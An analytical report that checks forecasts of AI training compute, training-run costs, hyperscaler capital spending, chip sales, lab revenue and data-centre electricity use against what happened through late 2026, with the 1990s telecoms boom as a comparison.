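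Many forecasters had estimated the current cost and then applied a modest multiplier, which works for quantities that change slowly. But researchers later found that the cost was growing about 2.4-fold a year, which implies a multiplier of nearly six over the two years to the end of 2024. Some participants also started from outdated hardware prices. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90 percent interval for 2024.

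### When a run would cost a billion dollars

The 2.4-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the cost of the hardware and electricity used in the largest runs since 2016. For each run, they counted the cost of the chips in proportion to how much of their useful life it used. They projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That date is still ahead, but another year of 2.4-fold growth from Bengio and colleagues' $500 million would give $1.2 billion at the start of 2027, in line with the projection.

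Amodei expected costs to rise much faster. In April 2024 he said that models then in training would cost close to $1 billion and that runs in 2025 and 2026 would cost $5–10 billion.

Astra's final run probably cost much less. Its 100,000 GPUs would need about 0.2 GW of IT power. A site of that size costs its owner $1.7–2.1 billion a year, or about $0.4 billion for 78 days. A lab renting the same chips for that time at recent five-year contract prices would pay $0.4–0.8 billion. Measured this way, the most expensive known run of 2026 still cost less than $1 billion.

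But Amodei's figures look better if they refer to something broader than the final run.

| What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-6 Astra, 78 days | $0.4–0.8bn |
| The site used for that run, at Epoch's price | about $7.6bn |
| OpenAI's research computing for 2025 | about $9bn (projected) |

A lab's chief executive has to raise money for both the cluster and the research programme, so $5–10 billion would be a natural figure to give for the cost of a generation of models. Forecasts made in conversation are hard to score because the speaker rarely defines the quantity being forecast. Cottier and colleagues defined theirs, so anyone can check their forecast in 2027.

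### Growth of four to five times a year

In 2024, Epoch AI recommended fourfold to fivefold annual growth as the baseline for forecasting training compute. To test this rate, it started from GPT-3 and calculated how much compute later record-setting models should have used.

| Growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
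| Fivefold a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Epoch's estimate of the actual run | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The good match overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the growth rate was estimated from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. When Epoch used only models released before GPT-3, the growth rate ranged from 3.2-fold a year for all notable models to 6.9-fold for the largest. The compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra falls within the range these rates predict, but by September 2026 that range extends from about 4 × 10^26 to more than 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is too wide to be useful for planning a data centre.

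Models released after the analysis are a better test. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. By September 2026 it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the estimate for Astra. Fivefold annual growth would have led to 5.3 × 10^27 FLOP by the same date. The highest known training compute only doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra, which put it eight months behind the fourfold trend and a year behind the fivefold one.

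In mid-2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of four to six. This is higher than the 3.7-fold annual growth between GPT-3 and Astra because Epoch fitted a trend through many models. GPT-3 was unusually large for a language model in 2020, so measuring from it makes later growth look slower. The fitted trend better describes the leading models as a group, but growth between record-holders is more relevant to the size of the next cluster.

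### Aschenbrenner's cluster sizes

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, assumed that training compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold, a year. On that basis, it forecast that the largest training cluster would grow from about 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 0.1 GW in 2024 to a million drawing 1 GW in 2026.

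A year later, an independent audit found that the largest clusters were behind the forecast. The forecast for June 2025 was 300,000 H100-equivalents and 0.3 GW, but the largest training jobs the audit could confirm used 100,000 to 150,000 chips and about 0.15 GW. That put them seven months behind on power and seven to eleven months behind on chips. The audit attributed the delay to networking, cooling and power supply, since companies had already bought enough chips for larger clusters. Even the audit's figures may have been too high, because Meta had a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s for its Llama 4 models but used only about 32,000 to train the largest of them.

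By late 2026 the largest sites had caught up with Aschenbrenner's forecast. Under the audit's dating, the forecast for the end of November 2026 was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents and 1.6 GW. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1.25 GW of IT power, or about 1.7 GW of facility power. Aschenbrenner didn't specify which kind of power he meant, but the forecast was off by less than three months on either measure.

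Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, though, and the chips at a site aren't necessarily all used for one training run. Astra's 100,000 GPUs equal about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the forecast line's value for mid-2026. Measured by the chips known to have been used for one model, the buildout was about 14 months behind the forecast. The gap may soon narrow, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang said after Astra's release that OpenAI would bring 400,000 GPUs online next. Those would equal a million H100s, about the estimated size of Stargate Abilene.

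The essay's most accurate forecast was of the number of operations used in a training run. Growth of 3.2-fold a year from GPT-4 gives 1.1 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, within 15 percent of the estimate for Astra. That match is partly luck, because other models were much further from this trend. At the time of the audit, the training compute for xAI's Grok 3 was more than twice what the trend implied, while the figure for Claude Opus 4, a very speculative estimate, was a little over half.

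At the same growth rate, the largest cluster would need 10 GW in 2028. The largest site in Epoch's projections for mid-2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.26 GW. That would put the forecast about 15 months ahead of events again, unless a lab trains one model across several linked campuses.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional lab, OpenBrain, year by year and gives figures for the lab's compute. Early in 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

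For each quantity, the group measured the actual change as a percentage of the change forecast in the scenario. Overall progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, but compute grew mostly on schedule. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally, instead of averaging by category, raises the median to 84 percent.

The largest single run may have been an exception. The group's best guess was that no leading company had completed a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It stressed that it was extremely uncertain because companies reveal so little. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 suggests some growth in 2025, so the two groups may differ on the size of GPT-4.5, how to count Grok 4's training, or what counts as "substantially" larger.

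OpenAI's reported capacity supports the good grade for total compute. In the scenario, OpenBrain had 2 GW and about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.9 GW and 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the latter. The scenario's figure for electrical power was almost exactly right, while OpenAI's computing power was three or four months behind the scenario.

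The scenario was less accurate about the largest training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain had released a model trained with 10^27 operations by late 2025. Astra reached about that much training compute in September 2026, roughly ten months later. The grading came out before Astra, so it could not account for this.

### Why the largest run can fall behind total compute

OpenAI had 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI, but its largest training run grew much more slowly. At 30 percent of peak speed, the computers it had at the end of 2025 could perform about 3.3 × 10^28 operations in a year, and Astra's final run needed about 3 percent of that. OpenAI could therefore have trained a much larger model without buying more chips, and doubling its fleet would not necessarily have led to a larger run.

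Some of the remaining capacity serves users. OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for users in 2024, and divided it about evenly between the two in 2025. A successful product can therefore take chips away from training the next model, though it also brings in money to rent more.

Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, and that the pattern was similar at other labs. Researchers need to test a new method many times on small models before risking months of a large cluster's time on it.

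Reinforcement learning has also given labs another way to improve a model after pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without further pre-training. While such gains take little compute, a lab has less reason to start with a larger model.

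GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model falling below the trend. Each new numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had disappointed many people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, thinks OpenAI believed GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Astra reached about 10^27 operations roughly a year after GPT-5 came out.

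Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI chose to put off the larger run. Applying the new reinforcement-learning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute, and competitors were releasing models quickly. Meanwhile, OpenAI's research compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Anyone who looked only at GPT-5 would have wrongly concluded that the buildout was shrinking during a period of rapid growth.

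Epoch expected the pause to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. This appears to have been right, since Astra used about twice as much training compute as Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knew of as late as July 2026.

The pause also made it less clear what counts as one run. The AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training a single base model further in different ways. An analyst can count the shared pre-training compute once or count it again for each model, and can include or leave out the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. The same problem arose with AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

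The gap has been smaller across the whole industry than at OpenAI. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest known training run grew 3.1-fold a year between GPT-4 and Astra, so its share of the world total has changed little. Forecasts that training runs will grow four- or fivefold a year can be right only if that share rises.

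The largest training run's share of total capacity would have to rise faster in future, because the supply of new chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow towards the same rate. For the largest run to grow fourfold a year, its share would then have to rise by 60 percent a year.

### Simple extrapolation and expert judgement

The table compares the forecasts. "Behind" means events were slower than forecast. For cost forecasts, the gap in months is based on an assumed growth rate of 2.4-fold a year.

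| Forecast | Method | Outcome it is compared with | Error | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018, extended from GPT-3 | trend | largest run, September 2026 | 600 times too high | 33 behind |
| Cotra, 2020 | model with judgement | cost of a run, 2025 | 2 times too high | 10 behind |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | median judgement | cost of a run, 2024 | 3 times too low | 14 ahead |
| Amodei, 2024 | insider's statement | cost of Astra's final run | 6–25 times too high | 25–44 behind |
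| Epoch AI, 2024, fourfold growth | trend | largest run, September 2026 | 2.5 times too high | 8 behind |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | trend | largest run, September 2026 | 1.1 times too high | 1 behind |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | trend | computing power of largest site, November 2026 | 1.1 times too high | 1 behind |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | trend | chips used in one run, mid-2026 | 4 times too high | 14 behind |
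| *AI 2027*, 2025 | scenario | largest run, late 2025 | 2 times too high | 10 behind |

Every forecast except the superforecasters' was too high, though several of the errors are no larger than the uncertainty in the outcomes. The list may also be biased toward predictions of rapid growth, because they attract more attention than predictions of little change.

The trend forecasts from 2024 did well, which fits the results of the 2022 tournament. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Individual superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but neither group nor the median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

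This is a reason to start from the trend and to depart from it only on good evidence. It is weaker evidence about compute, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, including nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so a rule that predicted no change also beat individual forecasters. That rule would have been wrong by a factor of 50 for training compute after GPT-4.

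The superforecasters' error on the cost of training was part of a wider tendency to underestimate AI. On four questions about AI test results, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the experts.

The tournament also does not settle which trend to extend. OpenAI's 2018 trend line and Epoch's later one both extrapolate the growth in compute of the largest training runs, but from the same starting point they differ more than 300-fold by 2026. A forecaster has to use judgement to choose the starting date, the models to count and the treatment of outliers such as AlphaGo, and these choices are not visible in the resulting formula.

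Current forecasts for 2028 are much closer together. Training compute would reach about 10^28 operations in September 2028 if it grew 3.2-fold a year starting from Astra, and 1.6 × 10^28 if it grew fourfold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts 2 × 10^28, but warns that a model of that size would have less than a quarter of the training data it needed. All three forecasts extend much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

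None of these methods would detect a slowdown in growth quickly. Even with data up to May 2024, Epoch could only date the slowdown around 2018 to between October 2016 and August 2019. If growth in the largest runs began to slow in 2026, it could take years of data on new models to distinguish that slowdown from another pause like the one around GPT-5.

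## How forecasts of spending, revenue and electricity use compare with what happened

Most forecasts of training compute were too high, but forecasts of the industry's spending and revenue have mostly been too low. Analysts first estimated that four hyperscalers would spend $253 billion on capex in 2025, and the companies spent $416 billion. Forecasts of electricity use go back further, and some have been too high and others too low.

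### Hyperscaler capex

Guidance is roughly how much a company tells investors it plans to spend in a year. The consensus is the typical estimate from analysts at banks and research firms. The table gives both for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, in billions of dollars.

| Forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, September 2024 | – | 253 | 284 |
| Analysts, start of the year | about 200 | 280 | 540 |
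| Company guidance, start of the year | no total | 320 | 640 |
| Company guidance, October | – | – | 720–740 |
| Outcome | 251 | 416 | about 515 by the end of September |

Most of the analysts' estimates come from Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026), and the one for the start of 2026 comes from Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. The guidance comes from The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The outcomes for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) and *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which count finance leases as well as purchases.

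The analysts' totals and the 2025 outcome define spending slightly differently. The analysts' totals probably leave out finance leases, which came to $29 billion at Microsoft in 2025, and may include Oracle. Without Microsoft's leases, the 2025 outcome would be about $387 billion, still 53 percent above the first estimate.

Analysts' forecasts were too low mainly because they expected growth to slow. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied growth of about 20 percent, but actual growth exceeded 50 percent in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In December 2025, analysts expected growth to fall to 25 percent by the end of 2026, but it was 84 percent in the third quarter of that year.

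Estimates stayed low even when much of the year was over. In August 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) expected the four companies to spend nearly $200 billion that year, a fifth less than they actually spent. A year later, according to Morningstar, analysts expected Microsoft's capex to rise by only $7 billion in 2026, but Microsoft's latest plan implies an increase of about $52 billion.

Analysts' consensus forecast depends partly on company guidance. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta announced spending plans with a combined midpoint of $505 billion, $134 billion more than analysts had modelled. The consensus for all the hyperscalers rose by $127 billion during the same earnings season, so analysts mostly copied the companies' new numbers into their models.

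Company guidance has been closer to the outcome, but also low. Only Meta gave a figure for 2024. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024) quotes the other three promising increases in general terms, such as "notably larger" at Google. According to MediaPost's *How Much Do Amazon, Google, Microsoft Spend And Earn From AI?*, Meta's guidance in January 2024 was $30–35 billion, and Meta spent $39 billion.

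Comparing the $320 billion planned for 2025 with actual spending makes guidance look less accurate than it was, because the total includes $80 billion that Microsoft planned for the year to June 2025. The other three companies planned about $243 billion and spent $298 billion, 23 percent more. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* records that they had raised their plans to about $288 billion by October 2025, within 4 percent of what they spent. Guidance given that late isn't always so accurate. In October 2024 Amazon expected to spend $75 billion that year, but it spent $84 billion.

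Meta's 2025 capex followed the usual pattern of exceeding earlier forecasts. In November 2024 the consensus forecast was $50.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). Three months later Meta planned to spend $60–65 billion, and it eventually spent $72 billion.

Microsoft wrongly predicted in its early 2025 guidance that capex growth would slow in the fiscal year starting that July. In October, it said growth would speed up. During this episode, which Fitzgerald calls "The Big Pause", Microsoft slowed construction and gave up gigawatts of leases.

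A simple trend predicted 2026 capex better than the consensus did. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that the capex of five companies, including Oracle, had grown 70 percent a year, which would give $770 billion in 2026. In February 2026 the consensus for the same five was a little over $600 billion, though that figure used fiscal years (Buchbinder 2026, *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*). Together, the five now plan to spend as much as $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Some analysts were also close in February, when Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, estimated about $750 billion.

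Spending can exceed forecasts without adding computing power when prices rise. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion to cover the higher cost of memory it had already planned to buy.

In October 2026 the four companies' combined guidance fell slightly, which was unusual. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. To reach the bottom of the new range, the four need to spend about $205 billion in the fourth quarter, slightly less than they spent in the third.

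### Chip sales

In mid-2025 analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $245 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2027. It will probably be at least $417 billion, 70 percent more than they expected. That total is the sum of data-centre sales alone for the first quarter, revenue of about $96 billion for the second and $115.8 billion for the third, and Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the fourth, which Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports. Kindig describes a larger revision, to $561.5 billion, but that figure is probably for the following fiscal year.

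Older forecasts missed by more. Bajarin's review of research from 2023 and 2024 includes a June 2023 forecast that sales of all AI computing chips would reach $125 billion in 2027. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 alone. Nvidia's figure includes networking and complete systems, so the two aren't quite comparable, but that matters much less than the fact that it covers a quarter and the forecast covers a year.

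The table compares actual results with some of the forecasts Bajarin collected. The packaging result is Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | When made | Outcome | Outcome compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 25,000–30,000 wafers a month | August 2023 | 65,000–75,000 | about 2.5 times |
| Memory sales, 2024 | $130bn | late 2023 | $165bn | 27% higher |
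| All semiconductor sales, 2024 | $645bn | January 2024 | $630.5bn | 2% lower |
| All semiconductor sales, 2025 | $718bn | January 2024 | $795.6bn | 11% higher |

Forecasts for the whole semiconductor market were much more accurate than forecasts for the parts that AI uses most. Chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers still made up much of the market, so a large error about AI had a smaller effect on the total. In the packaging forecast, packaging was unlikely to remain a serious bottleneck after 2024, but it was still limiting TSMC's customers in July 2026.

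Memory sales were also forecast to level off. A 2024 forecast put them at $206 billion in 2025 and $214 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Bajarin now estimates $550–570 billion for 2026.

Forecasters of the wider market have also moved their dates earlier. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, expects world data-centre capex to pass $1 trillion in 2026. A year earlier, the firm had expected this to happen in 2029.

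### AI lab revenue

AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI progress over the year. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

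Part of the error came from an outdated revenue figure. The survey gave the labs' current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was several months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct base, so the old figure explains about 40 percent of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, by 4.8-fold.

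These forecasters were not sceptical about AI, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they forecast a score of 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Their accuracy on some AI tests did not help them predict how much customers would pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic alone had $26.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of about $107 billion, three and a half times the three-lab total at the end of 2025.

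Forecasts of how widely businesses would use AI have sometimes been too high. In one survey in Bajarin's review, technology chiefs expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. Later surveys of chief information officers found AI in production at 30 percent of companies that year and 39 percent in 2025. Revenue could still beat forecasts because the customers who did adopt AI used a great deal of it. Limited adoption leaves room for growth, but it also makes sales depend more on a smaller group of heavy users.

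### Electricity use

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes magazine that computers and the internet already used about 13 percent of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted the equipment in use, estimated how much power each type drew, and concluded in 2001 that office and network equipment used about 74 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 2 percent of the country's electricity. For comparison, a 1 GW site running at full power all year would use 8.8 TWh.

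Later forecasts concentrated on data centres.

| Forecast | Year it was for | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2007 | 2011 | over 100 TWh in the US | about 70 TWh |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | 2020 | 73 TWh in the US | 76 TWh by 2018 |
| International Energy Agency, January 2024 | 2026 | 620–1,050 TWh worldwide, including cryptocurrency | year not over |
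| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | 2028 | 325–580 TWh in the US | too early |
| International Energy Agency, April 2025 | 2030 | 945 TWh worldwide, without cryptocurrency | too early |

The Environmental Protection Agency had projected that American data centres' electricity use would keep growing rapidly, as it had in the early 2000s, but it then stayed almost flat for years. Companies moved work from small, half-idle server rooms to large data centres, ran several jobs on each server and wasted less power on cooling. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres did 550 percent more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6 percent more electricity.

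Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast was too low because it assumed that data centers' electricity use would stay flat. The lab's 2024 report estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of American electricity. Their use would have to grow 13 to 27 percent a year from 2023 to match the report's forecast for 2028.

Full-year consumption for 2026 isn't known yet, but construction gives some indication. Consumption would have to grow by an average of about 81 TWh a year to reach the top of Berkeley Lab's range, and by about 30 TWh a year to reach the bottom. If the United States opens 15 GW of data centers in 2026, the lower of the two current estimates, and they draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, they will use 79–105 TWh a year. At that pace, consumption would end up in the upper part of the range, provided that customers fill the buildings and the new sites don't just replace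 older ones.

Efficiency will probably not flatten demand again in the same way. Facility power at hyperscalers is already only about 1.2 times IT power, so even perfect cooling would save no more than a sixth of the total. Chips are still becoming more efficient, but companies have used the gains to do more computing. Electricity forecasts also depend on ordinary computing, because AI was still a small part of the data-centre market in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025) forecast that AI's share would double to 30 percent in two years.

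The global forecasts are harder to check because the definitions changed. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated consumption at 460 TWh for 2022 with cryptocurrency included and 415 TWh for 2024 without it. The 2024 figure is lower because of the narrower definition, not because consumption fell.

Forecasts based on requests for grid connections have been much less reliable than these, because many requests are speculative, as in Texas. Berkeley Lab instead bases its forecasts on shipments of servers and chips, which companies have to pay for.

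### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s telephone and network companies built far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, partly because they believed a false claim about how fast internet traffic was growing. UUNET, the internet division of the telephone company WorldCom, told investors that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in a 1998 report. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs examined the available data and found that traffic was doubling about once a year.

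Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold in three years. A company that planned three years ahead using UUNET's number would have overestimated traffic about 250-fold. The number had been roughly right for a short period in 1995 and 1996, so the error came from assuming that an unusual burst of growth would continue.

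At the same time, new equipment let each fibre carry many more signals. In 2001 the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 3 percent of the installed fibre was in use. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

The AI buildout is similar in scale to the telecoms boom. Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscaler capex would need to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms peak as a share of the economy, and the four companies' current plans exceed that. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capex is higher relative to depreciation than it was in the dot-com boom. Companies that sell to the industry are again an important source of optimistic forecasts. Efficiency gains could again leave owners with more capacity than they need. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. So far, though,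 customers have used more computing as it has become cheaper.

The clearest difference from the telecoms boom is that customers are using what the companies build. In 2001 most of the fibre was unused, while in 2026 Amazon and Microsoft say they can't meet demand. Many telecoms companies had also borrowed heavily and had no older business to repay the debt. S&P Global considers today's spending extreme but thinks it doesn't yet rely on the kind of financing that made the earlier boom fragile. That advantage is shrinking, as the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

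Unused chips would also lose value faster than unused fibre. Much of the unused fibre became useful once traffic grew, and the financial historian John Turner calls such episodes a "useful bubble" in Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). After five years, the lasting benefit of an AI bubble would be mainly buildings and power connections.

### Why the errors point in different directions

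Spending forecasts have been too low and forecasts of sites and grid demand too high, because people make them for different purposes. A company's guidance covers spending it has largely decided on and leaves out projects it has yet to approve. Investors punish surprises, so the company also has reason to start with a number it is confident of reaching. Developers often risk little money by announcing a campus or asking for a grid connection, and they may gain a place in the queue, so forecasts of sites and grid demand include many projects that nobody will build.

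The two errors can occur at the same site. If a site costs more than planned and opens a year late, its capex is above the forecast and its capacity is below it. Long delays eventually reduce spending too, as Microsoft's October cut suggests, because companies pay for some equipment and leases only when the capacity arrives.

The pattern has exceptions. Berkeley Lab's 2016 electricity forecast was too low. A July 2024 forecast in Bajarin's review, that the average rack would draw 40 kilowatts by 2030, would also be too low if Nvidia's racks, which draw 120–142 kilowatts, become common. Dario Amodei's figures for the cost of a training run look too high if they refer only to the final run.

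The low capex forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are also weaker evidence than three separate mistakes would be, because they cover the same four companies in the same boom and analysts expected growth to slow each time. That assumption will be right if growth does slow.

These companies' spending has fallen below its trend before. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capex rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, or 28 percent a year. Extending that trend would have given a 2023 forecast of about $204 billion, 32 percent more than the $154 billion the companies spent. Amazon had expanded its warehouses and delivery network for pandemic demand that didn't last, and cut its total capex by 9 percent in 2022 and another 20 percent in 2023.

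Dow Jones reports that analysts have raised their first estimates of 2027 capex by an average of 183 percent across the five hyperscalers. The average increase over the previous decade was 33 percent, so first estimates usually run low, but the recent increases are unusually large. Because analysts have already corrected their estimates so much, the current ones are less likely to be too low than the first ones were, and more likely to be too high.

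People who say the new estimates are still too low often stand to gain from higher spending. Kindig and her investment fund own shares in Nvidia and Micron. Barton made a similar argument for the investment firm Coatue in late 2025, in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*. Both were right about 2026, but a good record during a boom is weak evidence that a forecaster would notice its end.

In August, the consensus forecast for the four companies' combined spending in 2027 was $934.5 billion. Another year of 70 percent growth would bring their spending to about $1.24 trillion, a third above the consensus. If spending stayed at its 2026 level of around $730 billion, the consensus would be 28 percent too high.
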